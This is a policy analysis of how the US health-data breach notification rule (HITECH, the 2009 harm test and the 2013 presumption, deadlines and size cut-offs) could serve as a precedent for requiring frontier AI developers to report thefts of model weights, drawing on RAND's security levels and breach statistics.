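# Health data breach notification as a precedent for reporting thefts of frontier AI model weights

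## Patient records, model weights and the duty to report a breach

A breach notification law requires an organisation that has lost control of sensitive data to report it, usually to the people the data describes, often to a regulator and sometimes to the press. In the United States, hospitals, insurers and their contractors have had to report breaches of unprotected patient data since 2009, and the federal government publishes a list of the larger breaches.

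Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold a different kind of sensitive file, the model's weights. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without its developer. California, New York and Illinois already require these companies to report certain "critical safety incidents". This reporting system for AI is still being developed, and its designers can learn from some seventeen years of practice under the health rule, though it is less clear how much of that practice applies to AI.

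### What breach notification is for

Supporters of these laws usually give two reasons for them. One is that victims can protect themselves. Someone who learns that a thief has their Social Security number can freeze their credit file or watch their bank statements, and the organisation that lost the number is often the only one able to warn them. The other is that having to announce breaches gives organisations a financial reason to spend more on security. A breach that stays secret costs the organisation fairly little, since most of the harm falls on other people, but announcing it means paying for letters and lawyers, losing some customers and perhaps attracting an investigator.

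Breach notification can warn victims and put pressure on organisations to spend on security. A warning is useful only if the organisation can find the victim and the victim can do something about the breach. The pressure requires neither, as long as the announcement hurts the organisation.

California passed the first general breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect the following year. Most other states had passed similar laws by the end of the decade, and the last two followed in 2018. Congress included a version for health care in the HITECH Act, which became law on 17 February 2009 as part of that year's economic stimulus package. The Act required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to issue regulations within 180 days. HHS (2009) issued them as an interim rule that took effect on 23 September.

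### Whom the health rule binds

The HITECH Act built on an older statute, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), whose rules govern the privacy and security of patient data. HIPAA's vocabulary comes up constantly in what follows:

- A *covered entity* is a health insurer, a clearinghouse that processes health transactions, or a provider (a hospital, a doctor's practice) that sends information such as insurance claims electronically.
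- A *business associate* is a contractor that handles patient data for a covered entity. Billing companies, transcription services and outside lawyers can all qualify.
- *Protected health information* is health information linked to an identifiable person, in any form, that one of these organisations holds or transmits.

Congress also ordered a parallel rule, under the Federal Trade Commission, for companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records.

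HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the resulting regulation, the Breach Notification Rule, and receives the breach reports. The rule presumes that a breach has happened whenever someone uses or discloses the data improperly. After a breach, the covered entity must notify the affected patients and HHS, and in larger cases the local media. A business associate that suffers a breach must tell the covered entity, which remains responsible for making sure that patients find out.

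The rule both helps victims and gives organisations an incentive to invest in security. According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, a summary of the regulation, the letter to patients must describe what happened, what kinds of information were involved, and what steps patients should take to protect themselves. The incentive is clearest in the exemption for encrypted data. An organisation that has encrypted its data to a specified standard and kept the key safe does not have to notify anyone when the encrypted data goes missing. A hospital that relies on firewalls instead must still send the letters, even if it complies fully with HIPAA's separate security requirements. Some commenters asked for access controls to count as well, but HHS refused on the ground that once somebody gets past an access control, the information behind it may be perfectly readable.

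### What a copy of the weights is worth

A large AI model is in practice a very long calculation. Its architecture determines the operations and their order, and its weights are the numbers those operations use. Training starts with more or less arbitrary numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs improve. The trained weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for.

The standard reference on protecting these files is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. It contains a useful comparison of costs. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. Someone who wants to reproduce a model from scratch needs the computing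 power, the data and the engineering knowledge that went into it. Someone with a copy of the weights needs chips to run it on and knowledge of the architecture, and RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights themselves. The prices are those of 2024, but the gap is so wide that they would have to move a very long way to change the conclusion. (A thief still needs serious hardware. Models of this size take up terabytes, and an ordinary laptop will not run them.)

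A stolen copy also lacks most of the model's safeguards. Developers run some safeguards on their own servers, where they can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These measures don't work on a copy running on someone else's machines. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, but further training can remove those refusals. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) considered this loss of safeguards a much more serious consequence of theft than the loss of intellectual property.

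The developer still has its own file, but it also cannot meaningfully recover the stolen weights, because the thief can keep making copies. A company can change a stolen password, but a stolen model will go on working for whoever holds it, even if the developer withdraws its own version from the market. The developer may not even notice the theft, since an advanced intruder can copy the weights and leave the original file unchanged, as the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the RAND study.

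### How someone might steal them

RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Four of the groups are ordinary hacking: exploiting software flaws, stealing or guessing login credentials, breaking the access-control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights. Others involve eavesdropping on networks, entering buildings, compromising a supplier, and using bribery, extortion or planted job candidates. The last group is specific to AI and includes attempts to reconstruct a model by studying its answers.

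Most of these attack methods are fairly ordinary. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. RAND also cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts disagreed a good deal about the more advanced methods but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

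RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop. For each level, it listed measures that would probably be needed.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, all copies monitored |
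| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

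The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on the size of the weights, the one physical property that helps the defender. With a cap of one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to send out. But RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure, with some thinking it incredibly useful and others thinking it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

The size and centralisation of model weights also matter for reporting. A set of weights is a definite object in known places, so a company can at least investigate whether it has been taken. The research ideas behind a model are much harder to locate and delimit, so a duty to report their loss would be difficult even to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended the RAND levels to such ideas and found them scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads,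 from which they can leak in a casual conversation.

### Where developers stand

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few trying out SL4 measures and some well behind. A year later, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from spring 2026, put frontier developers at roughly SL3 but noted that Anthropic had adopted some SL4 measures. If that is about right, these companies can expect to stop criminals and most rogue employees, but not a determined state.

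None of these placements is a measurement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published company safety policies, and weight security is a standard component of them, but a policy is only a statement of intent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argued that outsiders can see little detail of how developers safeguard their systems, and so have little means of checking the companies' claims. Incident reports matter partly because they would be among the few pieces of evidence about security that a company does not choose.

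### Two leaks and no confirmed theft

By 2024, according to a RAND study, the weights of at least one and perhaps two of the leading models of their day had leaked irretrievably. The study cited press accounts of leaks involving Meta's Llama in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

Meta had offered Llama's weights to researchers who applied for access, and within about two weeks of the announcement somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In Mistral's case, a model appeared online under another name, and the chief executive then confirmed that it was the company's and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both models got out through people the developer had entrusted with copies, or through their employees, so nobody needed to break into the developer's data centre. The health rule covers this situation in its provisions on business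 associates.

The aftermath shows how a developer loses control of its weights. The developer can ask a website to take a file down, but this does nothing about copies already on strangers' computers, and it cannot know who has them. These two cases are poor evidence about harm, however, because both models were far weaker than today's and both companies regularly shared weights with outsiders or published them outright.

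The more worrying event would be the theft of a leading closed model, whose weights the developer shares with nobody. As of early December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed such a theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes two related security lapses. In 2023, a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They were able to use the model, but nothing in the account suggests that they took its weights.

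US agencies have publicly alleged a different kind of copying, called distillation, which means putting many questions to a model and training a new one on its answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the agencies' warning that six firms based in China had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from leading American models. The copier never gets the original weights and ends up with a different set, which may imitate the original model well or poorly. This difference can matter less for public safety than it seems to. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to Congress on behalf of an industry body, Meserole (2026) warned that distillation passes on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But a rule that covers only stolen weights would not apply to distillation.

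The lack of a confirmed theft is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would be in a field where thefts reliably come to light. Intrusions by state-backed groups mostly go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovered a theft would also have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

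### What the comparison has to settle

A stolen patient file and a stolen model are alike in some respects. Both are copies, so the owner may not see anything missing. Both losses are permanent, since a disclosed diagnosis can't be made secret again. The organisation that was robbed usually knows first and has reasons to say nothing. Contractors hold much of the material. The health breach rules that address these features seem the natural ones to borrow, such as the presumption that improper access is reportable, the duties of business associates and the exemption for encrypted data.

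Much of the rest of the system depends on the number of patients affected, which determines how soon HHS must be told of a breach, whether the media must be told, and whether the case goes on the public list. The central step is a letter advising each affected patient on what to do next. When model weights are stolen, the developer has no list of people to notify. The potential victims are whoever the thief, or the thief's customers, eventually use the model against, and a letter could do little to help them. Details of how someone got at a frontier model could also be valuable to competitors and to the next attacker, whereas a patient record is of limited interest to a rival hospital. Using the health rule as a precedent therefore requires working out which parts depend on features the two kinds of theft share, which depend on there being patients to notify, and whether the rule would still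 give a developer enough reason to report without the parts that depend on patients.

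## When a health data breach must be reported

Whether an organisation must report an event under the health rule depends very little on how many patients the event affects. Even one letter in the wrong envelope can require a report. HHS has changed the legal test once, in 2013. From 2009 until then, a hospital had to notify patients only if it saw a significant risk of harm to them. Now it must notify them unless it can show that the data was probably safe. Anyone designing a reporting rule for stolen weights faces much the same choice between these two tests.

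### Incidents that never become breaches

HIPAA's Privacy Rule sets out who may use patient data and for what. A breach must be reported only if someone has acquired, accessed, used or disclosed protected health information in a way the rule does not permit. That covers a clerk who faxes a chart to the wrong office, a nurse who looks up a neighbour's record, and a burglar who steals a filing cabinet of patient records. It can also cover an employee who sends a legitimate recipient more of a record than the task required.

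HHS explained in 2009 that a lack of safeguards or staff training is not itself a breach, though it may well lead to one. A hospital that finds a badly protected server and establishes that nobody got in has nothing to report, so the rule produces no information about near misses. The rule also excludes records that a hospital has properly stripped of identifying details and the files a hospital keeps on its own employees.

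HHS recognises three exceptions for events that do violate the Privacy Rule:

- An employee or contractor comes across a record unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of their authority. Snooping doesn't qualify.
- Someone authorised to see patient data accidentally shares it with another authorised person at the same organisation. Physicians with privileges at a hospital qualify even if the hospital does not employ them.
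- The organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not have kept the information. If a nurse hands a patient someone else's discharge papers and takes them back before the patient could have read them, there is no breach. The same goes for misaddressed insurance statements that the post office returns unopened, but not for those that never come back.

The examples come from HHS's commentary on the rule, which the law firm Bricker Graydon reproduces on its reference page, *HIPAA Regulations*. The exceptions for staff and colleagues apply only as long as nobody misuses the information afterwards, and any such misuse counts as a new event. An organisation that relies on an exception must document why it applies.

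### Encrypted and destroyed data

The reporting rule exempts patient data that has been made unreadable. HHS accepts only two ways of doing this, encryption and destruction, and relies on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology for most of the details. To qualify, an organisation must shred or destroy paper records so thoroughly that nobody can reconstruct them, and blacking out names does not count. HHS also tells organisations to keep encryption keys on a separate device from the data or in a separate place.

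This legal test works well because it requires almost no judgement. The organisation only has to establish whether it had encrypted the data properly and whether the key is safe. Nobody has to guess what a thief wanted or what harm a patient might suffer.

A similar exemption for model weights might not cover weights that are in use. HHS distinguishes stored data, data moving through a network and data in use, and its list of valid encryption processes covers only the first two. A developer can encrypt a backup of its weights, and a thief who took the backup without the key would have nothing usable. But when a model is answering users, its weights are data in use. The chips have to compute with readable numbers, so disk encryption may not protect the weights from an intruder on a running server.

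### The harm test of 2009

If no exception applies and the data was readable, the organisation can either assess the risk or skip the assessment and notify everyone. The HITECH Act defined a breach as unauthorised access that "compromises the security or privacy" of the data, but did not define "compromises". In its 2009 interim rule, HHS took the word to mean that the event "poses a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual".

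HHS had two main reasons for using a harm threshold. Many state laws already used one, as did the policy that federal agencies followed for their own breaches, and HHS wanted the health rule to be consistent with them. Commenters had also warned that patients would get letters about events that posed no danger, and would then panic, spend money on needless precautions or stop paying attention to the letters.

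Under this test, the organisation considered its own efforts to limit the damage, who had received the data, whether anyone had opened the files, and what kind of information they contained. HHS suggested, for example, that disclosing a man's name and the fact that a hospital had treated him might not create a significant risk. A significant risk was much more likely if the disclosure also revealed that he was receiving cancer treatment or included his Social Security number.

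HHS received about 70 comments on this test. About 60 were in favour, from providers, insurers, professional associations and some members of Congress. About ten were against, mostly from other members of Congress and consumer groups. Supporters argued that the organisation involved knew the most about the incident and was best placed to judge its effects. Healthcare IT News' *HHS withdrawal of breach notification rule pleases privacy advocates* reported that the advocacy group Patient Privacy Rights objected to businesses making this decision about their own breaches. The members of Congress who opposed the test objected that Congress had not written a harm threshold into the HITECH Act, as HealthLeaders Media pointed out.

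HHS sent a draft final rule to the White House budget office for review on 14 May 2010. It withdrew the draft on 28 July, according to the HIPAA.com notice *HHS Pulls Breach Notification Final Rule*. In a statement reprinted in the blog post *Dare we hope* (2010), the department called the issue complex and promised a final rule "in the coming months". HealthLeaders Media asked OCR whether the harm threshold was the reason, but OCR would not say. The objections probably played a part, given what HHS did next, but no official confirmed this at the time. The harm threshold stayed in force in the meantime.

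### The presumption of 2013

The final rule took another two and a half years, coming out in January 2013 as part of HHS's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), known as the Omnibus Rule. According to the National Law Review's *HHS Releases HIPAA HITECH Omnibus Final Rule*, it took effect on 26 March 2013 and organisations had until 23 September to comply.

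The new rule introduced a presumption that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach. To avoid notifying, the organisation must demonstrate a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". It must weigh at least four factors, and the commentary that Bricker Graydon reproduces gives examples of each.

| Factor | Facts that favour no notice | Facts that favour notice |
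|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data, including how easily someone could identify the patients | Discharge dates and diagnoses that nobody could link to a person | Names with addresses and hospital numbers |
| Who used or received it | Another organisation bound by HIPAA | An employer who can match treatment dates to an employee's absences |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | A recovered laptop on which forensic analysis finds no access | A recipient who opened the envelope and read enough to spot the mistake |
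| How far the organisation has reduced the risk | A reliable recipient's assurance that it destroyed the data | An assurance from a stranger with no duty to protect the data |

HHS gave several reasons for the change. Some commenters could not tell whether the old rule required an organisation to notify unless it ruled out a significant risk, or only if it found one. HHS also acknowledged that some people may have read the harm test as setting a much higher bar than the department intended. And it agreed with critics that "harm to an individual" was too subjective and would lead organisations to different answers on similar facts.

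HHS did not go as far as some of those critics wanted, which was to require notice after every impermissible use or disclosure, with no assessment. HHS replied that this would be extremely burdensome and would produce many needless letters. Its example was a fax sent to the wrong medical practice, where the receiving physician calls to say that he has destroyed it. None of the three exceptions covers this, but HHS thought the sender might well be able to show a low probability of compromise. The department still accepted the argument about anxiety and apathy, but gave it less weight than before.

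The presumption was in some respects a smaller change than it sounds. The 2009 rule had already placed the burden of proof on the organisation, and HHS derived the four factors partly from the old list. The new rule does not define "compromised", and HHS's commentary on the sensitivity of the data refers to the chance that a recipient could use it "in a manner adverse to the individual", which brings back some of the old harm analysis. The clear change is that an organisation that cannot work out what happened to the data now has to notify.

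In 2013 HHS also ended the 2009 rule's automatic exemption for certain research data from which names, other direct identifiers, birth dates and zip codes had been removed. An organisation that loses such data must now carry out the same assessment as for any other data, although HHS expected most of these assessments to find that no report was needed.

### One laptop under both tests

Stolen laptops used to be common in health breach reports. In one case, a thief took an unencrypted laptop holding data on 148 people from a car belonging to an employee of QCA Health Plan, an Arkansas insurer. QCA reported the theft in February 2012, when the harm test was still in force, and encrypted its devices after discovering the breach. It later paid $250,000 to settle OCR's claims about its security, according to the law firm Gordon Rees.

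Varying the facts of a theft like this shows when the two tests lead to different outcomes. The results below apply HHS's published reasoning to invented facts, so the less certain ones are estimates of what an organisation could defend.

| The stolen laptop | 2009 harm test | 2013 presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted to the federal standard, key kept elsewhere | No notice | No notice |
| Unencrypted, with diagnoses and Social Security numbers, never recovered | Notice | Notice |
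| Unencrypted, with patients' names and addresses and no clinical details, never recovered | Arguably no notice | Probably notice |
| Unencrypted, recovered, and forensic analysis shows that nobody opened the files | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| Unencrypted, recovered, but the analysis cannot settle whether anyone opened the files | Depends on how the organisation rates the risk of harm | Probably notice |

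If the laptop was encrypted, neither test applies. If it held obviously sensitive data and stays missing, both tests require the organisation to notify the people affected. HHS said in 2009 that an organisation could not reasonably delay notice in the hope of getting a computer back.

The results differ for the list of names and addresses because HHS treated similar information differently in its two commentaries. In 2009 it thought that a name and the fact of hospital treatment might pose no significant risk. In 2013 it considered a list of names, addresses and hospital numbers "obviously identifiable" and expected an assessment to find more than a low probability of compromise. The results differ for the inconclusive analysis because of the burden of proof. In 2009 an organisation could argue that harm to patients was unlikely because laptop thieves generally want the hardware. After 2013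 that argument may still help a little, but it does not demonstrate that nobody read the files.

### Whether reporting rose

Breach reports rose after the harm test was removed, as would be expected if the test had been letting organisations keep quiet. Most of the increase was in breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, which organisations can report to OCR once a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New HIPAA Reports to Congress Shed Light on OCR Enforcement* (2014) lists 25,705 of these small breaches in 2011 and 21,194 in 2012. By 2017 there were about 60,300, nearly three times the 2012 total. The 2017 figure is an estimate that combines the total of 60,707 breach reports in Medical Economics' *Number of data breaches continues to rise* with the growth rates that JD Supra published. Larger breaches rose by only about half over the same five years, from 222 in 2012, according to Bricker &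 Eckler's *Federal Government Report on Data Breaches in Health Care*, to 342 in 2017, according to HIPAA Journal.

This is roughly the pattern we would expect from the new standard. A hacker's theft of thousands of files would usually have met either standard, but a hospital could once have dismissed a test result put in the wrong patient's envelope as harmless.

It is still weak evidence that the new test caused the increase, because other things changed over the same years:

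- Contractors became directly liable for many HIPAA violations on 23 September 2013, the same day that organisations had to start using the new test. This probably explains little of the rise in small breaches, since contractors filed only 2% of those reports in 2024 (although hospitals also report breaches that happen at their contractors).
- Complaints to OCR reached a record 12,974 in 2013, up 2,517 on the year before, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* compliance. Hospitals may have been reporting more because patients were complaining more.
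- Enforcement was becoming more expensive for violators. Davis Wright Tremaine counted six settlements in four months of 2014, worth about $7.79 million, or double the total for all of 2013.
- Small breaches no longer looked safe to ignore. Willis and Bourque (2014), in *Five Lessons from OCR's Report to Congress on Breaches and HIPAA Rules*, discussed the first settlement over a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, which OCR had reached with the Hospice of North Idaho after the theft of a laptop. Then in August 2016 the HHS Office for Civil Rights (2016) announced that its regional offices would investigate more of these cases.

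Comparing 2012 with 2017 cannot separate these causes. Figures from just after the switch would be more useful, but the available ones are limited and don't agree very well. *Health privacy* (McNeil, 2014) cites a trade article's report of one tally, in which breach reports rose nearly 46% in the first five months of 2014 compared with a year earlier. Larger breaches show no lasting jump of that size. OCR, which reviews every larger breach, opened 257 of these reviews in 2013, and HIPAA Journal counted 270 such breaches in 2015. The presumption most likely led hospitals to report many small breaches that they would previously not have disclosed, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

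Small breaches don't seem to have caused the feared flood of letters. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) counted 74,299 of them in its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024. They affected 340,618 people, or fewer than five per report and about one American in a thousand. Most involved mistakes such as misdirected mail, or employees looking at records without authorization. The 663 larger breaches affected about 243 million people, some 192 million of them in a single ransomware attack. If Americans have stopped reading breach letters, the large hacks are the likelier cause, and the old harm test would presumably have required notice of most of those too. The burden of the presumption falls more on the organisations, which have to assess and document tens of thousands of minor mistakes, and on OCR, which opened investigations into just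 two of that year's small breaches.

### Who carries the uncertainty

Ransomware shows what the presumption does when the facts are unclear. This is software that locks an organisation's files by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The criminals may never look at a single record, and under the 2009 test a hospital could have argued that they wanted money and had no interest in anyone's diagnosis. OCR's guidance of 2016 treats a ransomware attack on readable patient data as a presumed breach, because the attackers have taken control of the data. The hospital then has to show a low probability of compromise. (The attackers' own encryption does not earn the hospital an exemption, since the attackers hold the key.)

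The tests differ in how many guesses the organisation gets to make. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder read its files, and a 20% chance that reading them would lead to harm. The chance of harm is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, which a hospital that would rather not notify could call insignificant. Under the presumption, the main question is whether the intruder read the files, and few people would call a 30% chance low. Neither rule sets a percentage, so these numbers are only an illustration, but each additional guess gives the organisation another opportunity to justify not reporting.

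A guess about the harm from stolen model weights would be close to worthless. A hospital knows roughly what criminals do with Social Security numbers, but a developer would have to predict what an unknown thief, or anyone the thief passes the file to, will do with the model over several years. Under a harm-based trigger, a developer that could not make this prediction would have a defensible reason not to report. A presumption in favor of reporting avoids most of this problem, because the developer would mainly have to establish whether somebody got the file. The four factors would need rewriting, because weights have no counterpart to the likelihood of re-identifying a patient.

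Even whether somebody got the file can be hard to establish, and the developer holds almost all the evidence. If an intruder had access to the servers and the logs are missing, the developer would benefit from its poor records under a harm-based trigger. Under a presumption of breach, the missing logs would count against the developer, so it would have a reason to keep good ones. HHS argued in 2013 that the burden of proof gave organisations "adequate incentive" to assess incidents diligently. But in investigations during 2024, more than a decade after the change, OCR was still finding organisations that never reviewed their records of system activity, or did so only after something had gone wrong.

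The presumption also does nothing about breaches that an organisation fails to discover, including those it misses because it doesn't look. It applies only once somebody knows of an impermissible use or disclosure. HHS did not fully answer the complaint about organisations judging themselves, either. One commenter proposed that an independent body carry out the risk assessments, but HHS decided this was unnecessary. A hospital that concludes it need not notify keeps the assessment in its own files, where OCR will see it only if something else prompts an investigation.

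OCR probably cannot review every such decision, given tens of thousands of small incidents a year. But only a few companies develop frontier models, and serious intrusions into the systems that hold their weights should be much rarer than misdirected faxes. A regulator could reasonably require these developers to submit the assessments in which they decided that an intrusion was not reportable, since those are the decisions in which a developer has the most to gain from interpreting the evidence in its own favor.

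## Size cut-offs, deadlines and recipients in the health rule

Once a breach is reportable, the number of patients affected largely determines who must be told and how soon. A hospital that loses one patient's chart must write to that patient within 60 days but can wait until the following year to tell the regulator. If it loses 500 patients' charts, it must also tell the regulator within 60 days. A theft of model weights has no comparable number, so the designers of a reporting rule would need another way to separate urgent reports from routine ones.

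### Who must hear, and by when

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, the government's online text of the regulation, gives the deadlines.

| Recipient | Which breaches | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected patient | All | 60 days after discovery |
| HHS, through OCR | 500 or more people | Same time as the patients |
| HHS, through OCR | Fewer than 500 people | 60 days after the end of the calendar year of discovery |
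| Prominent media outlets | More than 500 residents of one state or jurisdiction | 60 days after discovery |

The organisation keeps a log of its small breaches during the year and then files a separate report on each. Suppose a clinic discovered a breach on 2 January 2024. It had to tell HHS by 2 March 2024 if the breach affected 500 patients, but had until 1 March 2025 if it affected 499. The deadline for notifying the patients was the same in both cases.

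Unlike the HHS threshold, the media threshold counts only residents of a single state. A breach affecting 600 people, half in Ohio and half in Indiana, must be reported to HHS promptly but does not require a press notice.

The letter to patients must be in plain language and go by first-class mail, or by email if the patient has agreed. It must describe the breach, give the dates of the breach and its discovery if known, explain what steps patients can take, say what the organisation is doing about the breach, and provide a way to ask questions. The media notice contains the same information. If the organisation lacks current addresses for ten or more people, it must post a notice on its home page for 90 days or place one in major local media. Either notice must include a toll-free number. If misuse seems imminent, the organisation may also telephone patients.

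### When the clock starts

The 60 days run from discovery, which the rule defines as the first day the organisation knew of the breach or would have known if it had exercised reasonable diligence. The knowledge of any employee or agent counts as the organisation's, except that of the person who committed the breach. If a receptionist notices on Monday that a box of records is missing and tells a manager on Friday, the 60 days run from Monday.

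According to the HHS commentary that Bricker Graydon reproduces, some commenters wanted the 60-day clock to start later, arguing that a suspected breach should not count as discovered until the organisation had confirmed all the facts. Others thought 60 days too short for a full investigation. HHS kept the earlier start but allowed organisations to send the required information in several mailings as they learned more. It also expects them to notify as soon as they reasonably can, so an organisation that has everything it needs on day 20 but posts its letters on day 59 may have broken the rule. However, "unreasonable delay" is much harder to prove than a missed 60-day deadline.

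A contractor, or "business associate", must tell its client about a breach within 60 days of discovering it and, as far as possible, name every patient involved. If the contractor is legally the client's agent, the client's own 60 days start when the contractor discovers the breach. Otherwise they normally start when the client finds out, so a patient could wait up to 120 days without anyone missing a deadline. The contract between them can set a shorter period.

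The organisation must delay any of these notices if a law enforcement official states that sending it would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. A written statement must specify the length of the delay, and the rule sets no maximum. An oral statement can delay notice for at most 30 days, and the organisation must record who made it.

The health rule's delay provision would probably matter more for model weights than for patient records, since a foreign state is one of the more likely thieves of a frontier model. The delay applies to the report to HHS as well as to the letters and press notices. A rule for weights could instead let officials postpone a public announcement while still requiring a confidential report to the regulator on time.

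### What the cut-off leaves until next year

The cut-off works well for identifying the breaches that affect the most people. The table compares the two most recent years covered by the annual reports of the HHS Office for Civil Rights.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of 500 or more people | 732 | 663 |
| People affected | 113,173,613 | 242,908,056 |
| Reports of fewer than 500 people | 68,315 | 74,299 |
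| People affected | 269,290 | 340,618 |
| Large breaches as a share of all reports | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Large breaches as a share of all people affected | 99.8% | 99.9% |

A regulator that reads only reports of large breaches as they come in handles about one report in a hundred and still covers nearly everyone affected. Even excluding the enormous ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, large breaches accounted for more than 99% of the people affected in 2024.

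The result looks worse if the purpose is to learn about attacks. Most small breaches are clerical, but 885 of those reported for 2024 were hacking or other IT incidents, compared with 534 of the large breaches. About 62% of these incidents therefore fell below the cut-off. The 885 small incidents affected 76,693 people, or about 87 each.

A hacker may break into a small clinic through the same flaw that later exposes a large hospital. Yet the clinic can wait until the following March to tell the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which may then do nothing with the report. OCR opened only nine investigations into small breaches from 2023, and even fewer into those from 2024. The number of patients affected is a reasonable measure of how many people need help, but a poor measure of how serious or instructive the intrusion was.

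The reporting deadline also depends on the organisation's own count of the people affected. Sentara Hospitals sent 577 patients' information to wrong addresses but reported a breach affecting only eight people, because it wrongly concluded that a mailing without a diagnosis or other medical details did not count. According to Health Data Management's *Sentara Hospitals reaches $2.175M HIPAA settlement with OCR*, HHS said that Sentara refused to correct the report even after OCR told it to. Nothing in the account suggests that Sentara was aiming for a number below 500, but the undercount moved the breach from the faster deadline for large breaches to yearly reporting.

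### Reporting 500 when the number is unknown

Many organisations reach day 60 without knowing how many patients a breach affected. HHS tells them to file an estimate and correct it later with an addendum. Quite a few seem to file 500 or 501, which puts the breach in the large category but gives no other information about its size.

The best available count of these placeholders comes from Bluesight, a software vendor. Vanwyk (2024), in *A Note About 500 Breach “Markers”*, found the figure 500 in 49 of the 488 reports then on OCR's list for 2024. At the end of 2023, 53 apparent placeholders from that year were uncorrected, and 38 of them still were in September 2024. Another 36 reports from 2019 to 2022 still showed 500, and at least nine of those involved ransomware. These counts are probably a little high because some breaches do affect exactly 500 people, but it is hard to believe that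 so many fell exactly on the legal threshold.

A placeholder figure lets OCR learn about a breach before the organisation has finished counting the people affected, but the regulation sets no date for correcting the figure. An organisation that files a placeholder of 500 on day 59 has met the reporting deadline, and Vanwyk described the website DataBreaches.net trying and failing to find out how HHS follows up on such reports.

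The missing numbers also leave the statistics unreliable for a long time. HIPAA Journal at one point counted about 185 million breached records on OCR's list for 2024 and warned that the total would rise as organisations replaced placeholder figures. OCR's annual report later gave a figure of 243 million people, although the two totals don't cover exactly the same breaches.

### How often reports come late

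Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence on delay in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*. They assembled a database of 374 ransomware attacks on hospitals, clinics and other providers from 2016 to 2021, using news reports, company statements and criminals' forums as well as official records. They then checked whether each attack appeared on OCR's list.

The researchers found reports to OCR for 290 of the attacks. OCR received 203 of these reports, or 70%, more than 60 days after the attack. Delays this long became more common, rising from 17 of the 35 reported attacks in 2016 to 53 of the 72 in 2021.

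The legal deadline runs from the date of discovery, so some of these reports may have been on time. The gap between attack and discovery is probably small in most cases, because victims notice ransomware when their files stop opening. Still, a hospital might argue that it learned only later that the attack had exposed patient data. Some of the 84 attacks missing from the list may have affected fewer than 500 people, and some organisations may have thought they had nothing to report if the criminals locked the files without copying them.

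These figures show that many organisations overran the 60 days. One would also expect a fixed limit to encourage organisations to wait for the deadline even when they had their facts ready early, but the figures don't measure how many did so.

OCR has penalised at least one organisation for reporting a breach late. In January 2017 it announced a $475,000 settlement with Presence Health, a large hospital network in Illinois. HHS described this as its first settlement over the untimely reporting of a breach. Neprash and colleagues therefore overstated the case when they later suggested that organisations report late because there is no sanction for it.

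The breach itself was simple. On 22 October 2013, a Presence hospital discovered that paper operating-room schedules with information on 836 patients had gone missing. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with the network records how long each notice took:

- HHS heard on 31 January 2014, after 101 days.
- The patients heard on 3 February, after 104 days.
- The media heard on 5 February, after 106 days.

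The hospital blamed miscommunication among its staff. OCR also found that the network had sent letters to patients late after several smaller breaches. Presence admitted no liability but agreed to rewrite its procedures and train its staff under a two-year corrective plan.

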